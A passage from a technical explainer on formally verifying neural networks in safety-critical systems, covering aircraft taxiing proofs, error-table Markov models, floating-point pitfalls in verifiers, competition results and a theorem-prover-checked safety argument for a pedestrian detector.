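- every real picture lies within some distance r of a picture the generator can make for the same state;
- the verifier bounds the steering angle over all pictures within r of the generated ones.

The steering angle for the real picture would then lie in the proved range. Katz and colleagues leave combining the generator with pixel noise to future work. The first condition would still rest on samples, and they measured their distances on the training pictures rather than new ones.

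They also narrowed the generator's input range after seeing their first verification results. The generator made flawed pictures when z₁ or z₂ was near either end of its range from −1 to 1, so they restricted both to between −0.8 and 0.8, which removes 36% of the combinations. They report that this barely affected the distances, so the change is probably harmless, but a safety argument would need to justify it independently of the proof's success.

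The training pictures came from a 200-metre stretch of one simulated runway, and Katz and colleagues leave other weather and times of day to future work. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, show how much such conditions can matter. They tested two versions of a larger taxiing network in a simulator and counted how often its estimate revealed that the aircraft was at least 2 metres off the centreline:

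| Training conditions | Test conditions | Violations the estimate revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 07:30 | 95% |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 10:15 | 87% |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Overcast, 07:30 | 85% |
| Clear mornings and afternoons | Overcast, 12:15 | 1% |
| Clear mornings and afternoons | Clear, 11:45 | 20% |

The second version missed nearly every violation under cloud, which was not in its training data. It also missed 80% of violations on a clear morning, so matching the weather is not enough. The proof concerns a different network, but a generator trained only on clear pictures would probably produce no overcast ones, so a proof based on it would not reveal such a failure.

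### A table of errors in place of the camera and the network

Păsăreanu and colleagues avoid modelling pictures altogether. They replace the camera and the network with a table of how often the network makes each error. This works for a network of any size, so they could use Boeing's 24-layer TaxiNet. They divided the aircraft's position into five classes and its heading into three, ran the network on 11,108 labelled pictures, and counted the estimates for each true class. For position, the shares are:

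| True position | Pictures | Far left | Near left | Centre | Near right | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | 398 | 25.4% | 36.4% | 38.2% | 0 | 0 |
| Near left | 2,693 | 0.4% | 36.8% | 62.6% | 0.1% | 0 |
| Centre | 4,084 | 0 | 1.0% | 84.2% | 14.8% | 0 |
| Near right | 3,304 | 0 | 0.1% | 33.9% | 65.8% | 0.2% |
| Far right | 629 | 0 | 0 | 24.0% | 40.4% | 35.6% |

The network gave the right position class for 62% of the pictures and the right heading class for 70%. It confused the left of the centreline with the right in eight pictures, according to Păsăreanu and colleagues' table, although their text says it never does. The heading errors are more serious. The network reported a left heading in 211 (10.7%) of the 1,972 pictures in which the aircraft was heading right.

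They then combined the table with simple rules for the controller and the aircraft's motion to build a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one and on chance. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, computes the probability that the chain ever reaches an error state. The error states are a position more than 8 metres from the centreline, which means the aircraft has left the taxiway, and a heading error above 35 degrees.

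The published table and rules are simple enough to follow by hand. An aircraft that starts on the centreline, pointing straight, can leave the taxiway after three decisions:

1. The controller steers right, usually because the network reports a left heading. The probability is 0.266, and the aircraft is now near right and heading right.
2. The controller goes straight when it should steer left, for example because the network reports "centre" and "straight". The probability is 0.199, and the aircraft is now far right.
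3. The controller goes straight again, with probability 0.172, and the aircraft leaves the taxiway.

Multiplying these gives 0.0091. The mirror-image route on the left adds less than 0.0001, so the modelled aircraft leaves the taxiway within three decisions about 0.9% of the time. That rate is about 9,000 times the example target in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024), which is one sideways runway overrun per million taxi operations.

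The coarse model probably accounts for part of this, because a single wrong turn moves the aircraft into a new position class. Păsăreanu and colleagues plan to use finer classes and to check the model against hardware simulations. Until then, the absolute number is weak evidence that a real aircraft is safe or unsafe, and the method is more useful for comparing designs.

One such comparison covers the system with and without a run-time guard. The guard is a set of rules that describe values inside the network that tend to accompany large errors. If a picture matches a rule, the system rejects it and takes another, and after ten rejections in a row it aborts. The guard rejected 17.9% of the pictures, and the network was more accurate on the rest, at 66% for position and 76% for heading. With the guard, the probability of leaving the taxiway within three decisions falls from 0.9% to 0.4%.

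### Errors that repeat and errors that nobody has seen

The chain draws a new, independent error at every step, but successive pictures from a moving aircraft are similar. If a long shadow causes the wrong decision at step 2, it may well cause the one at step 3. If the wrong decision at step 3 were then certain, the probability for this route would rise to 0.266 × 0.199, or about 5%, nearly six times the original figure. The generator method avoids this problem because it allows the worst picture at every step, but it gives no probabilities, so a developer cannot use it to argue that a possible failure is rare enough.

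If rejections are again assumed to be independent, the chance of ten in a row is 0.179¹⁰, about 3 in 100 million. Păsăreanu and colleagues take this low probability of aborting as a sign that the fail-safe works well. But if the paint is worn where the aircraft is, the next picture will show the same worn paint, so real systems would abort much more often. Aborting is safer than carrying on, but it makes the system less useful.

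The stated assumptions are that conditions stay the same over time and that the pictures are independent samples from those conditions. The table therefore gives no error rate for fog if the sample contains no fog. A developer could build a separate table for each kind of weather, but only for recorded weather.

The zeros in the table are also uncertain estimates. None of the 398 far-left pictures produced an estimate on the right, but by the same reasoning as for the racing car's test runs, this shows with 95% confidence only that the probability of such an error is below about 0.75%. The error matters because the controller would then usually steer left, off the taxiway. Showing with the same confidence that its probability is below one in a million would take about 3 million far-left pictures without such an error.

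Păsăreanu and colleagues used the tool FACT to compute confidence intervals from the counts. They left out errors they had never observed, because including them made the analysis too slow. In the one case where they could compare results with and without those errors, the difference was very small. The intervals cover only three decisions because FACT did not finish within two hours on longer runs, whereas PRISM handled a limit of 30 steps in under 0.1 seconds. The input for the guarded system lists 2,984 correct centre pictures where the row total implies 2,894, which is probably a copying error. The effect is small, but an assessor would want FACT to read its counts directly from the test records.

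A third approach is to bound the error separately in each region, as Geng and colleagues did for the racing car in 2025. This would also cover persistent errors, and it needs no generator. For taxiing, the bounds would have to come from recorded runs in each kind of weather.

### The safety argument for taxiing

Asaadi, Denney and Pai worked on a safety argument for the Boeing system over several papers. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2023), in *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, show how to get from the hazard to the network:

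- **System safety:** the aircraft does not run off the side of the runway.
- **System reliability:** its true cross-track error stays within a required limit.
- **Network reliability:** the network's position estimates are accurate enough, which they express as a probability distribution over its error.

The limit is 2 metres, based on performance objectives from professional pilots. The claim about the network does not imply the claim above it because, as Asaadi and colleagues point out, an aircraft can exceed the limit even if the network estimates its position accurately, for example if the controller responds badly.

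A Bayesian network therefore also models the whole system, linking the camera images, the estimates and the true position through conditional probabilities. It computes the probability that the aircraft is within the 2-metre limit and predicts this probability for the next two seconds. If the probability of being outside the limit reaches 30%, the claim no longer holds, and the aircraft can slow down or stop. In the overcast test at 12:15, this model detected 99% of the violations, compared with 1% for the taxiing network's own estimates. It also raised false alarms in 20% of the cases in which the aircraft was within the limit.

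Denney and Pai add a bow-tie diagram, which shows a hazard's causes on the left, its consequences on the right and protective barriers in between. Their example is an aircraft taxiing at 25 knots on a wet runway at dusk, in low visibility. The two causes shown are a controller malfunction and centreline markings that the camera cannot see. Four barriers should prevent the aircraft from exceeding its permitted offset: run-time monitoring, a backup controller, redundancy and a switch away from the camera-based estimate. If these barriers fail, emergency braking should prevent an overrun.

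The written argument follows the diagram from right to left. An overrun is acceptably unlikely because its causes are acceptably controlled, and they are controlled because every barrier works and every initiating event has the stated probability. Test results and operating records support the claims about the barriers and initiating events.

A diagram in *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) lists verification of machine learning, along with hardware and software verification and simulation, as external material that the safety case draws on. Asaadi and colleagues suggest formally verifying the Bayesian network, which is far simpler than the taxiing network. Neither paper uses a proof about the taxiing network as the main support for the top claim.

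The generator proof could support one more claim in this structure, that estimation errors alone do not take the aircraft off the runway while the markings are visible. It would not fit the bow-tie example, though, because the proof assumes a speed of 5 metres per second (about 10 knots) while the example has 25 knots, and the generator's pictures do not include a wet runway at dusk. The error table could supply a probability that the aircraft exceeds its offset, but only if it used pictures from that scenario and allowed for errors that repeat.

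A proof also stays the same when the operation changes. If an operator raised the taxiing speed, the generator proof would remain correct but would no longer cover the operation. Denney and Pai worry about "practical drift", in which operators gradually relax a safeguard because nothing has gone wrong. In their illustration, the switch away from the camera fails in 8 of 32 tests before deployment, then in 4 of 10 taxi operations after operators let it trigger later. The estimated probability of an overrun rises from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000. The numbers are invented, and even the first estimate is above their example target of one in a million, but the example shows how operating records can change a claim. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025), which discusses inspection robots, argues that keeping development evidence apart from operating evidence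 leads to fragmented arguments that are hard to maintain.

As a partial remedy, Denney and colleagues attach a run-time condition to a piece of evidence, such as a check that the network's current inputs resemble its training data. If the check fails, the tool recolours the claims that depend on that evidence. A developer could likewise count the generator proof only while the current picture is within distance r of one the generator can make. This check would have to run quickly on the aircraft, and the argument would need evidence that it works.

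They also apply the approach to visual landing, where networks estimate the aircraft's position and orientation from pictures. They attach a measure to each level of the argument. These range from the overlap between estimated and true bounding boxes in test pictures, through the accuracy of position estimates in simulation and flight tests, to the number of short landings per 10,000. A proof that small pixel changes barely move a bounding box would support only the lowest level. Extending the argument from there to short landings raises the same problem as in taxiing, because each estimate changes the flight path and therefore the next picture.

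Other teams have relied on testing and monitoring for the taxiing system. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* uses the VerifAI toolkit to search simulated runway scenarios for failures and then retrain the network. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that VerifAI can find counterexamples but cannot give guarantees. Collins Aerospace added run-time monitors to the Boeing platform, and the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal describes a demonstration in which the monitors kept the aircraft safe despite a simulated defect in its learned component. Monitoring makes the safety argument less dependent on the network, but the argument then needs evidence that the monitors also catch defects that were not simulated.

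## When the verifier or the deployed code differs from the mathematics

The taxiing proofs, like most of the others so far, treat the network as a function on real numbers, which can have endlessly many digits. Verifiers and on-board computers work with a limited number of digits, and their software can contain bugs. A "proved" answer can therefore be wrong about the network in the vehicle even if the input region, the plant model and the safety requirement are all correct. This can happen in three ways:

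- The verifier makes an error, through a bug or through rounding. If a bug made it skip the case in which the first unit of the warehouse cart's network is on, it would "prove" that the cart never exceeds 0.5 m/s in the right half of the aisle, where the true maximum is 1.
- The verifier is right about the exact mathematical network but ignores the rounding in the network's own calculations. An output with an exact maximum of 1 could come out as 1.0000001.
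- The verifier allows for rounding, but the on-board computer uses a different number format, or adds numbers in a different order, from the one the verifier assumed.

### How the order of additions changes a result

Computers usually store numbers in floating-point form, as a fixed number of binary digits multiplied by a power of two. The 64-bit format keeps 53 digits and the 32-bit format keeps 24. The 64-bit format can represent every whole number up to 2⁵³ (about 9 quadrillion) exactly, but just above that it can represent only even numbers.

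Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, illustrate the consequence with the sum 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³:

- Working from left to right, the computer cannot store 2⁵³ + 1, so it rounds it to 2⁵³. Subtracting 2⁵³ then gives 0.
- If the computer subtracts first, 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ is exactly 0, and adding 1 gives 1.

The number format can also change the result. Evaluated from left to right, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0 in 32-bit floating point and 1 in 64-bit.

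Every unit in a network adds up many products, and software libraries split these sums among processors to save time. The order of the additions therefore depends on the hardware, the library and the number of inputs processed at once, and it can vary from one run to the next. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, point out that ONNX, the file format in which the verifier competitions supply networks, does not necessarily fix the order. The file alone does not determine exactly what the deployed network will output.

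The differences are usually tiny, since a single 32-bit operation has a relative error of at most about 6 in 100 million. They matter when a property holds with no margin. Manino and colleagues give the example of the function x/(|x| + 1), which never decreases as x rises. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at x = 15.0000029. A monotonicity property like the ones for the bearing-life estimator could fail in the same way on a computer even though it holds mathematically. Such a small drop in the estimate would not matter to an engineer, so the property should include a tolerance.

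### Verifiers that researchers deliberately misled

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, mainly tested MIPVerify, a complete verifier that uses a mixed-integer linear program, like the exact solver in the Airbus study. They trained small image classifiers and chose 32 test images from each of two datasets. They ran the networks with five methods of computing the same layers, two on CPUs and three on GPUs, which made 320 cases. In 82 of them (26%), they found an image that the network misclassified inside a region that MIPVerify had certified as safe. The method with the largest rounding errors, which is also designed to be faster, accounted for 32 of the 82.

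Jia and Rinard started from darkened copies of test images that lay almost exactly at the edge of what the verifier could prove, so the 26% is not an error rate for ordinary use. They also tested CROWN, the bounding method that Airbus used before its exact solver. CROWN could not prove any of the edge cases from the handwritten-digit data, so it gave no wrong answers on them. It gave a wrong answer only for a network that Jia and Rinard had designed to cause one.

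Zombori and colleagues (2021) designed networks that exploit rounding errors in a verifier's solver. When Szász and colleagues repeated this attack on a wider set of tools, it produced wrong results in three verifiers, all of which rely on an optimisation solver. Verifiers that only propagate bounds through the network were not vulnerable.

Szász and colleagues then attacked the third weak point, the difference between the network the verifier analyses and the one that runs. They made versions of a digit classifier that behave normally in one computing environment and wrongly in another. The version that reacts to the number format classified 98.11% of test images correctly in one format and 0.11% in the other. They ran eight verifiers in ten configurations on 100 images.

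| Study | Source of the error | Verifiers misled | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and Rinard, 2020 | Rounding in the network and in the verifier | MIPVerify in 82 of 320 cases, CROWN on one specially designed network | A verifier that does not model rounding gives no guarantee against malicious inputs or weights |
| Zombori and colleagues, 2021, as repeated in 2025 | Rounding in the verifier's solver | 3 of 8 (a fourth stopped with a solver error) | A complete verifier can be unsound because of its solver |
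| Szász and colleagues, 2025 | Number format or order of additions in the deployed network | 8 of 8 | Soundness for the exact network does not imply soundness for the deployed one |

All ten configurations missed the change of number format and the hardest of three changes in the order of additions. Szász and colleagues found that none of the eight computing environments they tried produced that hardest order, but they argue that a sound verifier should still cover it, because it is hard to list every order a complex system might use. They also point out that running the verifier in more precise arithmetic would not help, since it would only give a more accurate proof about the exact network.

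Comparing the answers of two verifiers is a good way to find a bug in one of them. Their agreement is weak evidence that an assumption they share is correct, since all eight tools in these results agreed on the wrong answer.

People trying to break the tools built these networks and inputs. If a developer relies on a verifier to decide whether to accept a supplier's network, the safety argument needs evidence about who trained the network and who could have changed its weights. If the developer trained the network and controlled the files, the more relevant question is how often such errors happen by accident.

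### How likely rounding errors are by accident

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for accidental errors in the answers of a certifier that Tobler and colleagues had built. A certifier here is a program that checks local robustness with one short calculation instead of a search. It takes the margin m by which the winning score exceeds a competing score, and a number L that limits how much the margin can change per unit of change in the input. It certifies the input for a distance ε if, for every competing score,

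m > L·ε

As an invented example, suppose the margin is 4, L is 10 and ε is 0.3. The margin can fall by at most Lε = 3, which leaves at least 1. Rounding errors would have to add up to more than 1 to change the answer.

An incomplete certifier overestimates how much the network's output can change, which leaves some slack. A complete verifier leaves none, because it proves properties right up to the point where they stop holding.

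Murray found false certificates for three ordinary 32-bit image networks, but only for inputs he had specially searched for, and only at distances of less than about two millionths. He then searched around all of the roughly 22,500 certified test images for another ordinary image within the certified distance that the network would classify differently, and found none. The search could have missed some, but an accidental false certificate at a useful distance seems very unlikely for networks like these.

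In the 16-bit format, which many chips use to save time and memory, the false certificates appeared at distances up to about 0.009, thousands of times larger than before. When Murray deliberately altered the weights, 2.5% of the certificates for one dataset and 7.9% for another were false. Each network lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, so ordinary accuracy tests would probably not have revealed the problem.

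Manino and colleagues provide another rough measure. They translated competition benchmarks into C code and replayed the counterexamples that verifiers had found. For 2 of the 208 violated properties, none of the counterexamples worked in the code, so about 1% of these violations depended on how the computer did the arithmetic.

A developer can reduce the risk by proving a stricter limit than the safety argument needs, such as 1.2 m/s for the cart when the requirement is 1.5 m/s. Jia and Rinard warn that such a margin gives no guarantee by itself, because some networks magnify rounding errors. A margin is still sensible for a network the developer trained, especially if the developer also bounds the rounding error.

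### Wrong answers in the verifier competitions

Bugs probably cause more wrong answers than rounding does. The annual competitions provide the best public record, but they count several different things as "incorrect" results.

At VNN-COMP 2021, several tools contradicted each other, and tools could report a violation without producing a counterexample. The organisers settled contradictions by majority vote, according to *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023). *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021) acknowledges that the outvoted tool may have been right.

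Later penalties also need careful interpretation. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) lists 41 penalties for the tool NNV on an object-detection benchmark where no tool earned credit for a violation, so the penalized answers were probably false alarms. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) reports that NeuralSAT and CORA lost points only because they wrote their answers in a slightly different format.

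The 2025 results are more informative because the organisers scored them twice. They had found that the same counterexample could break a property on one computer and not on another. The first scoring therefore accepted only counterexamples that broke the property exactly on the organisers' computer, and the second also accepted those that missed by up to one millionth. Comparing the two sets of counts in Kaulen and colleagues gives the number of "proved" answers that the looser scoring overturned:

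| Tool | "Proved" answers accepted in the strict scoring | Overturned in the looser scoring |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,493 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,382 | 12 (0.9%) |
| SobolBox | 1,122 | 382 (34%) |
| PyRAT | 1,074 | 2 (0.2%) |
| CORA | 926 | 18 (1.9%) |
| nnenum | 810 | 0 |
| NNV | 747 | 19 (2.5%) |

A verifier's answer can be overturned even when its proof is correct. Ladner and colleagues explain that a tolerance changes the property being checked, so one tool can correctly prove the exact property while another finds an input that violates only the relaxed one. The distinction matters less for a safety argument, because a developer should not rely on a property in a deployed network if it fails when the limit moves by a millionth.

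For 2026 the organisers required the input of a counterexample to lie exactly inside the permitted region. If the output missed by up to one ten-thousandth, they accepted the counterexample without penalty but did not use it to mark another tool's proof as wrong. Incorrect results, which still include missing counterexamples, numbered 94 for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and 955 for Agate. Many of Agate's 955 are probably counterexamples that the organisers could not accept, since its developer describes it as an early implementation and it earned no credit for any violation.

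These counts can't give the probability that a given "proved" is false, because when only one tool settles a problem, or all the tools share an error, the organisers have no independent answer to check against. One benchmark avoids this problem by using 100 artificial networks whose correct answers, half "proved" and half "violated", are known from how the networks were built. A developer could easily run the exact version of the verifier that produced the safety evidence on a similar set. A perfect score would make gross bugs unlikely, but it would be little evidence against rare bugs or bugs in handling layers that the test networks lack.

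The earlier cases depend on these tools to different degrees. The hybrid controller for ACAS Xu relied on Reluplex for some of its boxes. Jia and Rinard note that researchers had seen both Reluplex and MIPVerify occasionally give incorrect results on large benchmarks. Marabou checked the satellite monitor. According to Murray, Marabou and α,β-CROWN both assume exact real arithmetic in the network and in their own calculations.

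### Proofs that a small program can check

A verifier can make its answer easier to trust by producing a proof certificate, a written justification that a separate program can check. For the cart's limit of 1.5 m/s, the certificate could list just the two linear formulas worked out earlier, 1 − x and x, and the inequality that rules out a speed above 1.5 m/s in each case (x ≥ 0 for the first and x ≤ 1 for the second).

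The checker has to confirm that the cases cover every possibility, that each formula follows from the network's weights, and that the listed inequalities add up to a contradiction. It does not have to search, and it can calculate with exact fractions. A program this simple is much easier to review than a verifier with a search strategy, a linear solver and code for graphics processors. If a bug in the verifier produces an invalid certificate, the checker should reject it.

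The main drawback of a certificate is its size, because it needs an entry for every case the verifier considered. Reluplex often needed about 30 splits for an ACAS Xu network, which could produce up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) cases, although a good search closes most branches much earlier. Bounds for larger networks take more arithmetic per case, and exact fractions can grow long.

Kaulen and colleagues list proofs from every tool as a longer-term goal for the competition, but the 2026 rules still awarded full points for an answer of "proved" with no proof attached. Certificates also address only errors inside the verifier. If a checked proof is about exact real numbers, a safety argument would need another step to apply it to the deployed network.

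### Certifiers that prove their own correctness or allow for rounding

Murray describes a different approach by Tobler and colleagues, who formally verified the certifier itself. This is possible because the check m > L·ε takes so little code. Their certifier uses exact fractions, so it makes no rounding errors of its own. They evaluated it on three image networks with 8 to 12 hidden layers of 128 to 512 units.

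Computing L requires a bound on how much each layer can stretch its input, and doing this in exact fractions took tens of hours for the CIFAR-10 network. The method works best on networks trained for it, because for other networks L is usually too large to certify anything useful. The certifier is formally verified, but its guarantee still assumes that the network computes exactly.

Murray removes that last assumption for 32-bit networks by adding an allowance E to the check, which becomes m > L·ε + E. Here E limits how far rounding can move the margin, both at the given input and at every other input within the distance ε. A second version of the method tightens E with measurements from running the network in the 64-bit format before deployment. The table shows the share of test inputs that each version certified on six networks:

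| Data | ε | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | Rounding included, with measurements | One-off set-up | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.3 | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% | 5.5 s | 2 ms |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 83.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% | 10 s | 4 ms |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.141 | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% | 20 s | 6 ms |
| HIGGS particle physics | 0.1 | 82.9% | 76.8% | 81.6% | 192 s | 4 ms |
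| EMNIST, 62 characters | 0.3 | 86.2% | 85.0% | 85.7% | 18 s | 4 ms |
| EMNIST, 47 characters | 0.3 | 77.8% | 74.1% | 76.2% | 91 s | 8 ms |

The times per input are for the version without measurements, on a laptop processor. The version with measurements took 5 to 16 milliseconds. Allowing for rounding had little effect on most of the networks, but on CIFAR-10 it removed more than half of the certificates. Murray attributes this to the inputs being large relative to the small distance ε, since a network of the same design lost only about one percentage point on handwritten characters.

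The certified regions are small. The distance ε is the Euclidean distance over all inputs. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 inputs, it allows every input to change by about 0.0025, which is less than one brightness level, or a few inputs to change by more. Some certified answers are also wrong. On the HIGGS data, the certifier approved 83% of the network's answers under exact arithmetic, but the network was right on only 72% of the data.

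ERAN, a tool that includes the DeepPoly method, also has a setting that covers 32-bit rounding. On four of the five image networks, that setting certified almost no correct answers, because its allowances for rounding build up from layer to layer. ERAN's settings for 64-bit analysis took roughly 0.1 to 0.6 seconds per image on a graphics processor. Neither tool lost any certificates to rounding in the 64-bit format, and neither could certify anything in the 16-bit format. Running a small network in the 64-bit format on the vehicle may be the easiest way to keep the guarantee.

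Murray counts DeepPoly as sound for floating-point networks, while Szász and colleagues showed that it does not account for some changes in number format and order of additions. Both can be right, because DeepPoly's bounds can hold for one format and order and fail for others. A developer who cites such a bound has to show that the vehicle uses the format and order for which the bound holds.

No single program yet has all of these strengths. Tobler and colleagues' certifier is formally verified but ignores rounding in the network. Murray checked the theory of his method in Rocq, a theorem prover, but the program that applies it is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. He used generative AI to help write both the Rocq proofs and the Python. Rocq checks a proof regardless of who wrote it, though a person still has to confirm that the theorem states what was intended. The Python has no comparable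 check, and he validated it by reproducing the verified certifier's results on three networks.

### Verifying the code of the network

Another way to account for rounding errors is to verify the program that will run in the vehicle. Software verifiers can analyse C code, including its floating-point operations. Manino and colleagues wrote 912 neural-network problems with known answers, ranging from single mathematical functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters, and tested eight verifiers on them. Each verifier had 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory per problem.

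On average the tools answered 11% of the problems correctly and 3% incorrectly, and did not decide the rest. They solved 42% of the problems about single layers. CBMC was the only tool that solved any of the 296 problems about control networks with two layers of 64 to 256 units, and it solved 80. No tool solved any of 35 problems about networks with two or three layers of 32 to 64 units. An ACAS Xu network has six layers of 50 units, so most of these tools probably could not verify one.

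Of the 225 wrong answers, 215 were false alarms. The other 10, all from the tool PeSCo, were "safe" answers for faulty programs. A developer who relied only on "safe" answers would therefore rarely have been misled, but this is partly because the tools gave few "safe" answers.

The results for ESBMC, one of the eight tools, also varied a lot between versions. Its 2023 version gave 295 wrong answers. Manino and colleagues, who help develop the tool, traced these to a faulty implementation of a general verification algorithm. Nobody had noticed the fault until they released an earlier set of these problems. The 2024 version gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones, the 2025 version 231 correct and 10 wrong, and the 2026 version 114 correct and none wrong.

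Even a successful proof about C code depends on the compiler, the mathematical library and the chip. About a fifth of the problems call standard library functions, such as the exponential, whose exact results vary between systems. Supplying explicit code for these functions nearly eliminated wrong answers from two of the tools, but it also added code to analyse, and some tools then solved fewer problems.

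### Making the deployed network easier to verify

A developer can instead change the vehicle to match the proof more closely. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds cover the deployed result if the verifier and the network use the same number format, rounding and fixed order of additions. A simple on-board processor that adds numbers one after another can meet this condition more easily than a graphics processor that splits the work differently from run to run. The computation is slower, though, and the developer has to check that the compiler does not reorder the additions.

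Replacing floating-point numbers with whole-number multiples of a fixed step goes further, because every implementation can round to the same answer if the steps are large compared with any possible rounding error. Jia and Rinard recommend this approach but note that researchers have studied the robust training of such networks much less. For a controller with few inputs, the German Aerospace Center's method of running the network on every grid point avoids the verifier, provided the run takes place on the target computer.

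### What the safety argument has to record

A reader can judge the proof only if the argument identifies the calculation that it covers. For the cart, an entry might contain the following, with invented details:

- Tool and version: version 2.3 of the verifier, with its settings and its results on a set of problems with known answers.
- Number format: 32-bit in the cart, and the verifier's bounds cover 32-bit rounding.
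- Hardware and software: the model of processor, the compiler and its settings, the library, and one input at a time.
- Order of operations: left to right, or a statement that the bounds hold for every order.
- Independent check: a separate program confirmed the certificate, or no check took place and the argument relies on other evidence, such as formal qualification of the tool.

If an engineer later updates the library or moves the network to another chip, the entry shows which premises need new evidence. Some of them may be easy to support. Only four operations in the cart's network can round, and no intermediate value exceeds 2. In the 32-bit format, the total error therefore stays below one millionth of a metre per second whatever order the operations run in, far less than the cart's margin of half a metre per second. A network with thousands of units needs a computed bound instead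 of this estimate.

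## A safety argument checked in a theorem prover

A safety argument can fail even when all its evidence is correct, because its claims may not follow from one another. In *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021) looked for such gaps by writing a short argument about a pedestrian detector in formal logic and trying to derive its goal from its evidence in PVS, an interactive theorem prover. A person chooses the proof steps, and PVS checks that each one is valid.

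### The argument about the pedestrian detector

The detector is a neural network that draws a box around each pedestrian in a camera image. Developers usually score a box by intersection over union, which is the area it shares with a box drawn by a human labeller, divided by the area the two cover together. Cheng and colleagues instead call a detection safe if the predicted box contains the whole labelled box, because a higher score does not always mean a safer prediction. A predicted box that covers four-fifths of the label and nothing else scores 0.8, but a vehicle that drives up to its edge could hit the person. A box that contains the whole label and is three times as large scores only 0.33, yet a vehicle that stays out of it cannot hit the person.

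The safety measure enlarges the width and height of every predicted box by fixed ratios. The developer works out how much wider and taller each prediction on the training images would have to be to cover its label, and keeps the largest ratios. In the paper's example, this makes every box predicted in the vehicle 1.9 times as wide and 1.2 times as tall.

The first version of the argument had two pieces of evidence, E1 and E2, and a goal, G1. Label(d) is the labelled box in image d, and Truth(d) is the box that the pedestrian really occupies:

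| | In words | In logic, for every image d |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | The training data faithfully represent the operating domain | For any relation B and any functions F and H: if B(F(Net(d)), H(d)) holds on all training images, it holds on all images in the operating domain |
| E2 | On the training data, the enlarged boxes cover the labels | Training(d) → Cover(Enlarge(Net(d)), Label(d)) |
| G1 | In the operating domain, the enlarged boxes cover the pedestrians | Domain(d) → Cover(Enlarge(Net(d)), Truth(d)) |

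### Where the derivation failed

E1 and E2 do not imply G1, because E2 is about labels and G1 is about pedestrians. Suppose a pedestrian is 60 pixels wide, the labeller left out an arm and drew a box 50 pixels wide, and the enlarged predicted box is 55 pixels wide. If this image is the only one in the training set and the operating domain, E1 and E2 are true and G1 is false.

Cheng and colleagues repaired the argument with two additions:

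- **E3:** on the training data, the label always contains the pedestrian. Training(d) → Cover(Label(d), Truth(d))
- **E4:** if A covers B and B covers C, then A covers C.

They used E2, E3 and E4 to prove a lemma, E5, that the enlarged boxes cover the pedestrians in all the training images. Applying E1 to E5 gives G1, and PVS accepted the proof.

E4 is obvious to a person, but the PVS file declares Cover without defining it, so E4 has to be an axiom. Defining boxes by their corners would have made it provable. E3 is more useful because it gives the developer a specific job, checking whether the labellers drew boxes around whole pedestrians.

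### A valid proof from an impossible premise

E1 is a much bigger problem than the missing claims. Cheng and colleagues call it an extremely strong condition, chosen to keep the example easy to follow, and they list a more realistic version as future work. Read literally, E1 can hold only if the developer trained the network on every image in the operating domain. To see this, let H assign one box to every training image and a different box to every other image, and let B be the relation that holds when its second box is the one H assigns to training images. B holds on all the training images, so by E1 it holds on every image in the operating domain. Every such image must therefore be a training image.

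The proof uses E1 only for the relation Cover, so it would be enough to assume that if the enlarged boxes cover the pedestrians on all the training images, they also cover them in the operating domain. This narrower premise could be true, but a sceptical reader would doubt it most. A single new image that needs a ratio of 2.0 would make it false. PVS can show that a conclusion follows from its premises, but a person still has to judge whether the premises are true.

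### Confidence figures that skip the derivation

Some methods assign a confidence value to each piece of evidence and combine the values up the tree. Many use Dempster–Shafer theory, which lets an assessor divide belief between a claim and its negation and leave the rest uncommitted. Cheng and colleagues warn that such a method could give 100% confidence in G1 when confidence in E1 and E2 is 100%, although G1 does not follow without E3. They conclude that the combined value is only an upper bound.

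The conclusion is right about the support the argument provides. If an assessor is only 90% sure of E3, the argument cannot justify more than 90% confidence in G1, even if E1 and E2 are certain. But G1 could be more than 90% likely to be true, because the boxes might cover every pedestrian for reasons the argument leaves out.

*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a study by Graydon and Holloway of 12 proposals for calculating confidence, five of them based on Dempster–Shafer theory or similar ideas. By slightly changing the proposers' own examples, they got implausible results from all 12. Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that the methods try to check the logic and measure confidence at once, and that probability is a poor tool for checking logic.

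### Whether every step should be a deduction

A step in a safety argument is deductive if the lower claims guarantee the higher one, and inductive if they only make it likely. *CoDefeater* (2024) describes inductive steps as typical. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who helped develop PVS, ask for steps that are "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary". They suggest that an author who cannot yet close a gap add an unsupported claim that something is missing, as a reminder. They are stricter in their 2024 paper, where they write that if the lower claims only strongly suggest the higher one, either the step is fallacious or some claims are missing, and a gap may hide a safety flaw. E3 is an example of such a missing claim.

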